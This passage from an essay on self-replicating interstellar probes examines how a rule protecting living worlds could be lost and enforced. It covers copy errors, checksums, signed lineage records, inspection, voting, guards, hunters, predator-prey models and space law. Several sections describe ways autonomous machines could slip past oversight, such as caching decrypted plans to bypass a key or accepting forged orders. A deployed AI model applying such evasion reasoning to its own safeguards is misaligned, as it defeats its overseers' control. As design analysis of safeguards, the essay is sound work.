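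All this assumes that damage to each copy is independent, which is hard to defend for copies inside one spacecraft. Suppose one in every hundred events that damage a copy damages all five. The probability of a shared failure is then 10^-6 per generation, and 100 billion copyings will include about 100,000 shared failures. Adding more copies makes no difference if the same event damages them too. Frequent comparisons don't help either, because no good copy remains from which to repair the others. To make shared failures as rare as independent ones, designers would have to ensure that fewer than one damaging event in ten million affects all the copies.

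A single burst of radiation could damage every memory in the craft. Marinko lists radiation damage, slow diffusion in solder joints and the growth of metal whiskers among the things that happen to machines on long voyages, and all of these would affect five identical memories at about the same rate. He adds that the repair systems age too. A worn factory of the kind Kowald describes might make five equally bad memories for each offspring. Even if all five memories were perfect, a fault in the circuit that counts their votes could give the wrong result.

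Designers could make the copies less likely to fail together by storing them in different kinds of memory, placing them far apart behind separate shielding, and using separate machines to write and compare them. The Space Shuttle had similar protection. Four of its computers ran the same program, and a fifth ran one written by a different company in case the first program contained a mistake. But each additional kind of memory needs its own materials and tools, and making even one kind from rock is already difficult for the probe's factory.

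### Harmless, fatal and rule-removing errors

Most errors would not produce a dangerous probe. Some have no effect, such as a change in memory the probe never uses. DNA tolerates some errors too, because several triplets of bases can specify the same amino acid, so a change in the third base often doesn't alter the protein. Other errors are fatal. If the plan for a furnace is wrong, the offspring can't smelt metal and will never reproduce. An error is dangerous only if it removes or weakens the rule and leaves the probe able to travel and copy itself.

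Ellery thinks that most mutations in a probe will make it fail outright, because engineered machines are brittle. He and Eiben suggest designing a replicator so that every mutation causes such a failure. They cite experiments in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, as evidence that a program may be able to replicate but not evolve, because every possible change stops it from copying itself.

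Brittleness protects the rule against copying errors less well than it protects a furnace. Every generation uses the furnace, so a defect shows up immediately. If living worlds are rare, the rule may go unused for dozens of generations. A probe that had lost it would still work well among lifeless asteroids, and would pass the defect to its offspring long before any of them found life. To expose such defects, the parent would have to test each offspring on simulated living worlds before launching it.

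A checksum can make many of these errors fatal. A random change to the text has only about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving a 32-bit checksum the same. If one copying in a billion damages the rule, 100 billion copyings will produce about 100 damaged texts, and the checksum will almost certainly detect them all. Wiley's confidence therefore seems justified for random damage to the words of the rule.

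The checking machinery is the weaker point. Ellery's review of cancer describes how a cell's mutation rate rises 100- to 1,000-fold when it loses the genes that repair mismatched DNA. The cell isn't yet cancerous, but its descendants are more likely to become so. A probe that lost its checking program could likewise still obey the rule. Suppose it has 12 rounds of copying left, which will produce 531,440 copies, and the chance of losing the rule in each copying has risen from one in a billion to one in a million. The chance that some descendant loses the rule then rises from about 1 in 2,000 to about 40 per cent. Each parent should therefore test its offspring's checking equipment as carefully as the rule itself.

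### Tying the rule to the factory

Designers could go further and make the rule necessary for a probe to build anything. Something similar occurs in some viruses, whose genes overlap so that the same stretch of DNA specifies two proteins, read from different starting points. Ellery and Eiben note that a change there can't be neutral, so overlapping genes evolve more slowly. If the text of the rule were also part of something the factory needed, an error in the rule would damage the factory.

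One way to keep the rule unchanged is to encrypt the factory's plans with a key calculated from every bit of the rule. To read the plans, the probe would have to calculate the key again from its own copy of the rule. If one bit had changed, the key would be different and the plans would decode as nonsense, so the probe could not reproduce.

Making so many errors fatal would reduce the number of probes only modestly. If 1 per cent of all offspring never worked, the population after 24 rounds of copying would be about 15 per cent smaller than planned.

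But a probe could keep the rule as a key and stop obeying it. The key depends on the rule's text, which does nothing unless another part of the machine checks it before digging. If that connection broke but the text stayed intact, the probe would still pass every checksum. Cancer is a close parallel. Many tumours have a mutation in the gene p53, which normally makes a damaged cell stop dividing or die. In others p53 is intact, but the cell makes too much of a second protein that keeps it inactive. Cells can also switch off a protective gene by attaching chemical tags to it, which according to Ellery is as effective as a mutation.

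To prevent that, designers could make the factory depend on applying the rule. For example, the survey that looks for life could double as the only source of the map that the diggers need to find ore, so a probe that skipped the survey would have no map. The diggers could also stay locked unless the clearance circuit sent a fresh permission, so that a broken connection would stop the mining. Cells may be a bad guide here because, on one theory that Ellery describes, they multiply by default and the body has to restrain them, while a machine can be designed to do nothing by default.

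Some faults would still bypass this safeguard. The survey might produce a good map, but an error in the last step could turn every "no" into a "yes". A probe might store the unscrambled plans and copy those, so that neither it nor its offspring would need the key again. A worn detector would give wrong results even without tampering, and a learning controller could come to interpret "life" more narrowly even if the rule's text stayed the same. Tying the rule to the factory makes accidental loss much less likely, because several things would have to go wrong together. It offers less protection against a probe able to redesign its own factory.

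### Selection against restraint

If obeying the rule slows reproduction, the descendants of a probe that loses it could become more common than the others. In an earlier example, a probe that mined a moon near a possibly living planet could build ten copies, while one that kept to the asteroid belt could build only eight. If probes face that choice in one system in five, breaking the rule gives an average advantage of roughly 5 per cent per generation.

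Over 24 generations this has little effect. The ratio of rule-breakers to other probes grows by a factor of 1.05^24, or about 3.2, so one in a billion becomes about three in a billion. Ellery makes a similar point about predatory probes when he says that filling the Galaxy takes too few generations for much evolution.

His reassurance holds only if the probes make long hops. With the same advantage, a share of one in a billion would grow to half the population in about 425 generations, and a lineage that moves ten light-years at a time might go through 10,000 generations. The advantage would be smaller if it came only from faster building and the probes spent most of their time in flight. If a probe flies for 100 years and builds for 1,000, building 5 per cent faster shortens each cycle by about 4.5 per cent. If it builds for five years instead, the cycle shortens by about a quarter of one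 per cent.

Selection would matter far more if the rule-breakers also lost their generation limit, because they would keep copying themselves after their relatives had stopped at 24 rounds. Even with no advantage in speed, a single such probe at the end of the programme could have 282 billion descendants after another 24 rounds, as long as it could still find material.

Losing the limit first may be the more likely route to that outcome. Probes that had lost only the limit would still leave living worlds alone, but they would keep making copies, and each copying would be another chance to lose the rule. If that chance is one in a billion, a single probe without a limit would, on average, have one descendant that lost the rule within about 19 rounds of copying. Designers should therefore protect the counter at least as well as the rule, and keep the two in separate hardware so that one fault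 can't remove both.

Designers can also reduce the advantage that probes gain by breaking the rule. A probe gains nothing by breaking a rule that doesn't hinder it. This is another reason to protect only the living worlds and leave most of each system's lifeless rock open to mining. A stricter rule might protect more worlds in the first generation but give probes that break it a larger advantage in every later generation.

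### Perfect copies of a mistake

Redundancy and error-correcting codes preserve whatever the designers wrote, including their mistakes. If the rule fails to recognise life under ice, every accurate copy will fail in the same way. On its first flight, in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a main guidance unit and an identical backup. Both ran the same software, which could not handle a number produced by the new rocket's faster flight, and they shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch, and adding more identical units would not have prevented this.

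If p, the chance of losing the rule in a single copying, is one in a billion, copying errors would remove it in about 100 of 100 billion copyings. A serious gap in the original rule would affect all 100 billion probes, so a 1 per cent chance of such a gap means an expected one billion faulty probes. The design is by far the larger risk, even counting the descendants of the 100 probes that lost the rule, and better codes can't reduce that risk.

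Good codes could also make a mistake in the rule harder to fix. Ellery wants read-only controllers to stop probes from deviating from their programs, but he also suggests that builders could broadcast new designs to upgrade old probes. A probe can't fully have both, because codes that keep a rule permanent will also undo a correction from home as if it were damage. Any way the builders leave to change the rule could also let a fault or a false message change it.

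## Enforcing the rule among machines light-years apart

Some probes may lose the rule however well the builders protect its text, and others may carry a version that was wrong from the start. Something then has to detect the fault and repair or stop the probe, and between the stars only radio messages and other probes can do that. One published plan describes how to steer probes by radio, and two population models describe probes that prey on each other. Most of the rest is inference from how engineers keep order in computer networks.

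### What light delay permits

A radio signal travels faster than any probe, so a correction always catches up eventually. If the builders send it T years after a probe left at a fraction v of light speed, it arrives after another

t = Tv / (1 − v)

years. The table uses T = 100. The last column is about warnings: if a probe leaves for a star ten light-years away and someone radios ahead at that moment, it shows how long before the probe the message arrives.

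| Speed of probe (fraction of light speed) | Time for the correction to catch it | Warning at a star ten light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 year | 990 years |
| 0.1 | 11 years | 90 years |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 900 years | 13 months |
| 0.99 | 9,900 years | 5 weeks |

Builders who want to be able to correct their probes therefore have a good reason to keep them slow.

Distance delays both the news of a fault and its correction. Suppose the leading probes advance at a tenth of light speed, and after 10,000 years one of them, 1,000 light-years from home, loses the rule. Its neighbours detect the fault immediately and report it. The report takes 1,000 years to reach the builders, and their correction catches the outermost descendants 2,222 years after the fault. By then the faulty lineage could have spread about 200 light-years in every direction, a region with more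 than 100,000 stars. A neighbour ten light-years away could have delivered the same correction in ten years. Fast enforcement therefore requires probes with the authority to correct each other, and the builders have to decide how far to trust them.

### Correction by signal

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012), by the mathematician Martin Barlow, gives the most complete published plan for controlling probes from Earth. The probes would fly at a hundredth of light speed, make hops of up to 100 light-years and take 1,000 years to build a factory and launch offspring. The first would go to the nearest 10 to 100 stars and set up robotic colonies. Every later colony would report to the colony that launched it and receive updated instructions from it, so orders from Earth would pass from colony to colony.

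The plan also has a rule for what happens if Earth falls silent. Every 100 years, the first colonies send Earth the question "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, they stop and send an order to all their descendants to build no more probes. A colony 50,000 light-years away would receive that order about 51,000 years after Earth fell silent. By then, at 11,000 years per generation, its descendants would have gone through four or five more rounds of copying. A colony that had lost contact with its parent would never receive the order. Designers could fix this with what network engineers call a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Each colony would then need a new yes from its parent before every launch, so a colony that lost contact would stop launching probes.

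Barlow suggests that a probe that finds complex life should report it and wait for instructions, either after building a factory and exploring the system or without doing anything else. A probe on the far side of the Galaxy might wait more than 100,000 years for an answer. The delay does the living world no harm as long as the probe does nothing in the meantime, so waiting without building is the safer choice. The procedure applies only to complex life, so a probe that found microbes would carry on as usual.

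### A channel that can remove the rule

A probe that accepts corrections can also accept false ones, and Barlow admits that updates would make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

The usual defence is a digital signature. The builders keep a secret key that produces signatures, and every probe carries a matching public key that can only check them. A colony that passes on an order then can't alter it without invalidating the signature. But the key has to stay secret for as long as the probes exist, and Barlow's exploration takes about 10 million years. Somebody could steal the key, or a mathematician could find a way to forge signatures. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures most widely used in recent decades, though replacements exist. The key's rightful owners might also change their minds. Whoever holds it in 50,000 years may think that sparing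 microbes was a superstition, and the probes would accept their signed order to abandon the rule.

The builders could limit the damage from forged orders by having probes accept only orders that add restrictions, such as closing a world, stopping a launch or ending all copying. A forger could then halt the exploration but couldn't open a living world to mining. But the builders could never relax a rule that turned out to be too strict.

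A better life detector is hard to fit into this scheme, because new software may find life that the old version missed but miss life that the old version would have found. The probe could run both and stay away if either found life. A malicious update could then put more worlds off limits but couldn't expose any that the old software protected, provided that the new software ran on separate hardware and couldn't interfere with the old.

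A legitimate correction to the rule would take 100,000 years to travel from one edge of the Galaxy to the other, and until it reached every probe, two versions would be in force. Any probe that polices others would therefore have to accept both, or it would treat thousands of properly updated probes as mutants.

### Signed lineage records

Designers could let probes check each other's ancestry. No published scheme for interstellar probes seems to do this, but web browsers do something similar when they check a site's certificate. Each probe would have a secret key and a public key. Its parent would sign a short record containing the new probe's public key, its generation number and a checksum of its rule. The grandparent would have signed the parent's record, and so on back to the builders. At a kilobyte per generation, a probe with 10,000 ancestors would carry only ten megabytes of records.

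A neighbour could detect a breach from a missing link in the chain, a mismatched checksum, or a report that the probe had mined a living world. It would then broadcast a revocation, a signed notice that the probe's record is no longer valid. The notice would reach the next star 90 years before a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed.

It is less clear what probes at the next star could do about one that breaks the rule. Revoking a website's certificate works because browsers then refuse to connect, and the site needs visitors. A probe that gets its materials from rock and its energy from sunlight doesn't need other probes. Revocation would hinder it only if designers had made it depend on others, for example for a share of a supply of parts that no probe can make.

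The record also proves only who vouched for a probe. A parent that has lost the rule can still sign offspring that lack it and give them the correct checksum. It could also exceed its quota by issuing the same serial numbers in two different systems. If the systems are 50 light-years apart, nobody can discover the duplication for at least 25 years. Anyone who obtained an early probe's key could revoke its entire branch, so revocation should only stop those probes from copying themselves.

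### Inspection by an independent machine

Wiley relies on intelligent parent probes to spot abnormal offspring, which is the closest published idea to independent inspection. An independent inspector could also catch faults that the parent shares with its offspring. For example, two lineages with different designs could travel in pairs, each inspecting the other's new copies. The inspector would test the copy's memory, life detector and response to simulated living worlds, as already suggested for parents. It would withhold a necessary part, such as the key that unlocks the engine, until the copy passed.

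Suppose, for illustration, that one copying in a billion loses the rule and the inspector misses one faulty copy in 1,000. Over 100 billion copyings, inspection reduces the expected number of faulty probes that get through from 100 to 0.1. But if one fault in a hundred is of a kind the inspector can't detect, about one faulty probe still gets through, and reducing the inspector's ordinary mistakes further would hardly help.

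Inspectors also have to be built by a different factory from the one they inspect. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, which inserted a secret entrance into other programs and into every new version of itself. The source code looked clean because the fault was in the compiler. If a probe's factory built its own inspectors, it could likewise build the same blind spot into all of them, and their blueprints would look fine. So lineages would have to inspect each other in pairs, each building its inspectors with its own tools, and the first probe would have to carry two complete kinds of factory. If one lineage of a pair died out, the other would have to stop copying itself or carry on without inspection.

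Barlow suggests that after the first million or so systems, most stars get a reduced probe that can explore but can't reproduce, and only those with something interesting get a full one. This would make inspection easier by cutting the number of times a full probe is copied from about 100 billion to 100 million. Even without any inspector, the expected number of lost rules would fall to 0.1.

### Agreement before replication

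Designers could also require several probes to approve each new copy. Engineers use such votes in computer networks where some machines may fail or send false messages. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that a group exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 machines to reach agreement when f of them are faulty, so tolerating one faulty machine requires at least four machines in total. The requirement is looser if the messages are signed.

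For probes, the vote could use a split key. The parent stores the plans for some vital part in encrypted form, and four neighbours each hold a share of the key. Any three shares unlock the plans, while two reveal nothing. Before sending its share, each neighbour checks the parent's record and compares the parent's survey of the system with its own observations. If they don't match, the neighbour treats this as a breach and withholds its share. Without three shares, the parent can't build the part unless it has kept the plans from last time, so each generation needs a new key.

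With neighbours ten light-years away, a vote takes about 20 years. That is short compared with the 1,000 years that Freitas's factory needs, but it would be the slowest step for Ellery's quick factories. A vote at each of 10,000 hops would add 200,000 years to a crossing that takes about a million. Barlow expects nearby colonies to agree by radio on which stars each will explore, but he doesn't include a vote on whether to copy. He notes that the radio delay is small compared with the time for building and flying.

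Voting among neighbouring probes is very reliable if their faults are independent. If each neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, three out of four will be faulty only about four times in a billion. But neighbours are usually close relatives, and if they share a parent that lost the rule, all four may be faulty together. The most reliable votes would come from distant cousins, whose branches separated long ago, but these will often be far away, which makes the vote slow. Voting also stops a lineage whose neighbours have stopped working, which is a safe failure for living worlds.

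### Guards

A guard is a probe stationed in the system of a protected world to keep other probes away from it. Barlow describes something close to this when he considers a probe arriving in a system where another civilisation already has machines. Braking takes so much energy that the machines there will detect the probe, and it arrives short of fuel. They could then quarantine or disable it.

A guard in the outer system could hardly miss a probe like Freitas's as it braked. To slow the probe's 560,000 tonnes from 12 per cent of light speed in about four years, the engine would have to release energy at an average of at least 3 × 10^15 watts, more than 100 times what human civilisation uses. The guard could then request the newcomer's lineage record, tell it which worlds are closed and, if it ignored the message, disable it before it started to mine.

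A probe that didn't brake would be much harder to stop. At full speed, the same 560,000 tonnes would carry roughly the energy usually estimated for the impact that killed the dinosaurs. If the guard blew the probe apart, the fragments would continue along nearly the same path, so the guard would have to act early enough for them to miss the planet.

The guard also has to last, perhaps for billions of years, so it would have to repeatedly rebuild itself from local rock. This would permanently keep a self-replicating machine in the kind of system that most needs protection from such machines.

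### Hunters

Hunter probes would pursue probes that break the rule, wherever they were. Several papers discuss predatory probes, but nearly always as the result of accidental mutation, so the idea of building them to enforce the rule is mostly inference.

Chasing rule-breaking probes would go badly, even if the hunters were faster. Suppose the hunters fly at 0.12 of light speed and the rule-breakers at 0.1, with a lead of 100 light-years. The chase takes 5,000 years if the hunters never stop to copy themselves, and longer if they do. Wiley points out that hunters that stop less often might overtake the rule-breakers in one direction, but the rule-breakers are spreading in every direction.

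He does allow that predators could confine a population if they arose at enough separate points around it. For probes built as police, this is more promising than a chase, because radio can alert those already ahead of the rule-breakers. But the police probes would need to be nearly everywhere beforehand, so the builders would have to launch a second, armed population across the Galaxy to control the first.

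Hunters also have trouble identifying their targets, because a probe may already have harmed a living world by the time its behaviour shows that it has lost the rule. The threat of destruction won't deter a probe that lost the rule through a fault, such as a broken circuit, unless it can predict how the hunters will respond.

### Two models of predatory probes

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on the others. Their suggestion led to two mathematical models built to test whether such predators could explain why nobody has seen any alien probes.

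In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan placed 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy and joined them into a network along which probes could travel. At each star, the number of prey R and predators P, both in thousands, follow a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits:

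dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP − outflow + inflow

dP/dt = eRP − mP − outflow + inflow

Here b is the rate at which prey copy themselves, K is the largest number a system can support, a is the rate at which predators destroy them, e is the rate at which predators multiply by consuming prey, and m is the rate at which predators die. The flow between two stars depends on the probes' speed and the distance. In the basic runs, with time in millions of years, b was 0.6, K was 20, a was 1.333, and e and m were both 1. Forgan started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at a single star.

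The predator and prey populations rose and fell, then settled. When Forgan let the growth rates or capacities vary from star to star, the populations kept oscillating, but large numbers of prey survived in every case. He concluded that predators don't explain the absence of probes.

The equations show why the predators never wipe out the prey. Ignoring travel between stars, the number of predators holds steady only when R = m/e, which here means 1,000 prey per star. Below that, the predators starve faster than they multiply, and the prey recover. Each system could support 20,000 prey, so the predators remove about 95 per cent of them, but about half a million remain across the 500 stars.

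Forgan's predators can live only on other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unrealistic, because a mutant would still be able to mine rock. For x prey and y predators, they wrote:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new terms are Ay, the growth that predators get from ordinary materials, and Bx, the rate at which prey mutate into predators. The other letters stand for the growth of the prey (α), their losses to predators (β), the predators' gain from eating them (δ) and the predators' death rate (γ). Chen and colleagues assume that A is greater than γ, so predators can thrive without prey.

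This reverses the result, and the prey die out. With the values in the main example (α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01), the prey decline whenever the predator population, y, is above 1.98. The predators grow by at least 0.75 per unit of time regardless of the prey, so they soon pass that level and never fall back. The prey go extinct even if B is zero and mutation happened only once. But the total number of probes is hardly reduced, because the predators replace the prey and multiply about as fast as the original probes would have.

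Neither model was built to study policing. In both, predators attack any prey they meet, whereas police would have to pick out the rule-breakers and spare everyone else. The probes don't warn each other, and the later model doesn't represent space, so it can't show whether predators would ever catch an expanding front. Neither the prey's survival in Forgan's model nor their extinction in the later model therefore settles whether deliberate policing would work.

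The models suggest that hunters that depend on their catches for resources would leave some rule-breakers alive, because the hunters would die out before they caught the last ones. Hunters that can live on rock could catch them all, but nothing in the equations stops these hunters from multiplying. Designers would have to limit their numbers in some other way, and would be relying on the hunters to obey that limit more reliably than the probes obeyed theirs.

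Chen and colleagues also warn against a kill code that stops a probe from foraging for material once it no longer recognises the original design as its own kind. They fear that linking recognition to foraging would make a single mutation more likely to disrupt both, and might produce predators that live only on the original probes. They advise keeping the two separate. However, they want the probes to keep multiplying exponentially, which may matter much less to someone who wants to protect living worlds. Their warning is still a good reason to test how probes behave when a kill code only partly works.

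### Mistakes, arms races and armed neighbours

Suppose that hunters check all 282 billion probes, that one probe in a billion has lost the rule, and that the hunters wrongly condemn one sound probe in a million. They would find 282 rule-breakers and destroy 282,000 sound probes, 1,000 for each rule-breaker. The sound probes destroyed would include some with damaged records, worn transmitters or an older version of the rule. Hunters would also have to check each other, and two groups that disagreed about which hunters were faulty might fight.

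Fighting would favor the rule-breakers that hid best, copied themselves fastest or shot first, because they would be the ones to escape and pass on those traits. Barlow thinks that in an all-out war between fleets, both sides would drop their limits on the number of probes and use all the material they could get. He estimates this material at 10^22 to 10^23 kg per system, about four to 40 times the mass of our asteroid belt. So a war to enforce the protection rule could end the limits on copying and mining that go with it.

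Guards also pose a danger, because a weapon that can stop a starship can probably ruin a biosphere. Suppose 1% of 100 billion systems have life and each of these has one guard, for a billion guards in all. Each guard rebuilds itself every 1,000 years, with a one in a billion chance of losing the rule each time. After a billion years, about a million guards would have lost it, all armed and close to a living world. With the same error rate and long hops, copying the ordinary probes 100 billion times would leave about 1,600 without the rule, only about 16 of them in systems with life.

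These figures are illustrative, and they omit the case where guards would be most useful. A probe that broke the rule and had also lost its generation limit might eventually reach all billion living worlds. If each faulty guard ruins its world, armed guards are worth having only if there is more than about a one in 1,000 chance that such a runaway occurs and the guards stop it. Designers who had protected the generation counter well would be better off without armed guards.

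An unarmed beacon, orbiting far from the living world, would avoid most of these dangers. It would send approaching probes a signed message that the world is closed. This wouldn't stop a probe that had lost the rule, but it would help one that still had the rule but whose life detector had worn out, which may be the more common fault. At worst, a false beacon would close a lifeless system, and a broken one would leave probes to rely on their own surveys. The inhabitants might detect the signal, so the beacon should stay silent until it detects an approaching object braking.

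### Probes that never accepted the rule

All these arrangements depend on the probes sharing an origin. Probes launched by another species or a rival group of humans would carry no valid record and might have no protection rule.

Writers on extraterrestrials have discussed the general problem as the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but has set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes his prediction that we shall never find the others, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to make sure of it. If Ball was right, somebody has already made a similar rule work across the whole Galaxy.

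The standard objection is that a single defector could break such a policy. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) raises this objection for the case of one dissenting civilisation, and Forgan notes in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) that one message or one spacecraft would end the isolation. He adds that norms between species that evolved separately would need policing.

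Light delay makes agreement hard to reach in the first place, as Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, showed with a simple test. Suppose one civilisation becomes technological Δt years after another, at a distance of d light-years. Then calculate

H = (Δt)² − d²

If H is negative, the later civilisation develops its own customs before any signal from the earlier one can reach it. For example, H is negative for two civilisations that arise 5,000 years and 10,000 light-years apart. In simulations that placed civilisations at random around the Galaxy, H kept switching between positive and negative. Even in a sparsely populated version, the chain of influence broke at least once in each of the 30 runs.

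In the later study, Forgan grouped civilisations by who could have influenced whom, and usually found several "Galactic Cliques" instead of one Club. A single Club needed many civilisations that arose within a few million years of each other and lasted at least 250,000 years in one set of runs, or several million according to the paper's summary. Cliques that met later might still agree on a rule, or the strongest might impose one.

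Probes of a single lineage avoid this difficulty among themselves because they all inherit the same rule and don't have to negotiate it. The objection about one defector applies differently to foreign probes. One message to Earth would end secrecy permanently, whereas a protection rule that only half the Galaxy's probes obey still spares many worlds. But if the defector's probes copy themselves without limit, they can reach every star in a few million years, and the restraint of everyone else may only delay the damage.

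There is some evidence that this hasn't happened. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that nobody has ever taken over Earth for their own purposes, or we wouldn't be here. This evidence is weak, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had been spared. The asteroid belt provides better evidence, because somebody could have mined it without preventing human evolution. Barlow takes the unmined state of the Solar System as a sign that probes have never fought an all-out war in the Galaxy, though modest mining long ago might be hard to spot.

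Crawford thinks that the choice may come down to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", with "nothing" meaning that technological species have been very rare. He leans towards rarity, because he sees no reason why many species would all keep the same rules. If he is right, foreign probes will seldom be a problem. He also suggests checking lunar soil for unusual alloys, which could reveal hidden neighbours. Any species that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks, perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across, out between the stars. Even a strict quarantine around Earth might not keep them out.

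Barlow describes two situations in which a single defector would matter less. If new civilisations arise more than about 10 million years apart, the first to explore the Galaxy could occupy all of it before the next appears, and could then control what later civilisations do. If they arise more often, they might divide the Galaxy into zones with agreed boundaries. In either case, only one civilisation would control each living world, and a defector would have to get past its machines. But the controlling civilisation could use the same power to do as it liked with those worlds.

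Our probes might enter a region that another civilization's probes already guard. Those guards could follow a stricter rule than ours, one that puts a whole planetary system off limits if it contains life, and would then treat our probe as a violator for mining a lifeless moon there. A missing lineage record shows only that a machine is unfamiliar, so a hunter probe programmed to destroy every machine without one would start a war with the first foreign probe it met. It would be safer for our probe to stop building, send the foreign probe a list of the protected worlds, report home and wait for the other probe to act.

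## Law, agreement and the decision to launch

People can inspect, change or scrap a probe until it leaves, so the builders have the most control over a lineage before the first launch. Existing space law covers part of the decision to launch, though nobody wrote it with self-replicating machines in mind.

### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

The main law is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* of 1967, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. It binds states, and 114 of them had ratified it by April 2025, according to COSPAR (2025), the international Committee on Space Research. The treaty applies to outer space and "other celestial bodies", with no limit at the edge of the Solar System. (The Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states have joined, does have such a limit.)

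Article VI makes each state responsible for what its government, companies and citizens do in space. It also requires states to authorise private missions and give them "continuing supervision". No state could closely supervise a probe 1,000 light-years away, so on a strict reading Article VI may already forbid private self-replicating probes. A lenient government could reply that checking the design before launch and sending corrections afterwards is enough supervision. No court has had to decide which reading is right. The supervision clause doesn't apply to a government's own probes, although those must still comply with the rest of the treaty.

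It is less clear whether the law covers copies built at another star. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction and control over any launched object on its register. It also preserves the ownership of launched objects, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". *Spacecraft Satellites Space Objects*, a legal encyclopedia entry, treats that phrase as part of the treaty's description of a space object. The drafters probably had in mind a base assembled from parts sent from Earth, but a copied probe might contain nothing launched from Earth. Many national legal systems give a thing made from unowned material to its maker, so the owner of the first probe might also own its copies. But ownership would not give anyone practical control, and a state can't register a copy until it knows the copy exists.

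Article VI is a better basis for covering copies, because it applies to activities and not just to objects. A state that launches a machine designed to copy itself has started an activity, and the copying is part of it. Article VII, on liability, also covers a state that "procures the launching" of an object, which could describe building a probe that will launch others. Both arguments are untested, and they get weaker with time, because the responsible state may no longer exist after 10,000 years.

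Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies but doesn't define it. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) concludes from 50 years of practice that the phrase covers anything likely to compromise future research on life and its origins. On that reading, a probe that ruined a biosphere nobody would ever study might not break Article IX. The article also requires a state to consult others before an activity that could interfere with theirs, but no state is active at another star.

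Nobody could bring a claim under the Outer Space Treaty on behalf of a living world. The treaty makes a launching state liable only for damage to other parties to the treaty and their citizens or companies, so even a technological alien society would have no claim. Metalaw, a proposed body of law for relations between humans and aliens, was partly meant to fill this gap. The treaty also sets up no court or inspectorate, and a state can leave it on one year's notice.

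Supervision can fail even on short missions. An Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019 was carrying tardigrades, and Israel's space agency had probably not understood what was in the cargo.

### COSPAR's policy

COSPAR's planetary protection policy gives states detailed guidance on how to comply with Article IX. COSPAR (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and not legally binding, so it binds a mission only if a space agency or licensing office requires compliance. The committee approved the latest version in November 2025 and published it in January 2026.

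The policy sorts missions into five categories. Category I covers missions to bodies of no direct interest to research on the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io. Category II covers missions to bodies that are of interest, but where there is only a remote chance that contamination would spoil the research. If the chance is significant, orbiters and flybys fall into Category III and landers into Category IV. Category V covers missions that bring material back to Earth.

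The main change in 2026 is that every mission to an icy world, a round body with an outer layer mostly of water ice, now counts as Category III or IV by default. To get Category II, the mission team must show less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28 °C within a set period. No known Earth organism can reproduce below that temperature. The European mission JUICE qualified for Category II for Jupiter's moon Ganymede because researchers calculated that material would take at least 7,000 years to sink to a place that warm.

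This default works much like the clearance rule proposed earlier for probes, since an icy world keeps its protection until somebody shows that it needs less. JUICE shows that engineers can work with such a rule. But its team had years of measurements of Ganymede, and other scientists could check its calculation. A probe would have to decide without years of measurements or other scientists to check its work.

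The current policy would hardly restrain a self-replicating probe. It lists only targets in the Solar System, and its limits apply to biological and organic contamination, so a sterile machine could dig up most asteroids without exceeding any limit. The protection also expires, 50 years after launch for Mars and 1,000 years after the start of this century for icy worlds. Freitas's factory would take 1,000 years to build one offspring.

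The numerical limits were also set for a few missions. In general, the chance of contaminating a body should be no more than 1 in 1,000. If a lineage of probes ran exactly that risk at each of a billion living worlds, it would contaminate about a million of them.

*Planetary Protection & Biosafety* (2026), which announces a Royal Society theme issue, attributes the recent interest in planetary protection to new spacefaring nations and private companies. Both would also increase the number of groups able to launch a probe. COSPAR is unlikely to forbid a launch, because its 2025 report calls for planetary protection policy to "enable the exploration of the solar system, not prohibit it".

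### Planetary protection at other stars

Cockell (2006), in *Interstellar planetary protection*, proposed a sixth planetary protection category for craft bound for star systems where nobody knows the local conditions. Engineers would have to remove every living organism from orbiters and landers. Cockell assumes that a radiation dose of 18 million rads sterilises a spacecraft, so cosmic rays would sterilise a slow enough craft on the way. At an illustrative rate of 20 rads a year, this would take 900,000 years. A craft bound for the nearest star would then have to travel at less than a tenth of Voyager 1's speed, so any useful probe would need sterilising before launch.

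This rule would be easy to follow for a self-replicating probe, because engineers would have to sterilise only the first one, and its descendants would be made on airless moons. But sterilisation would not limit mining.

Gros wants less protection at other stars than in the Solar System, because he expects science to gain little there, and he would mainly protect complex life. He acknowledged in 2016 that seeding a planet that has its own microbes could flagrantly violate the current consensus on planetary protection. In 2019 he added that very sparse life will be hard to rule out, as Mars shows, and asked for protocols that set the level of confidence required before a mission acts.

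The philosopher James Schwartz (2018) argues in *Where no planetary protection policy has gone before* that the debate over planetary protection has a "life bias", because people treat a reason for protection as ethical only if it gives direct moral consideration to extraterrestrial life. He thinks there are equally ethical reasons to protect other places, including sites that matter to sciences other than astrobiology, and he extends the argument to interstellar exploration.

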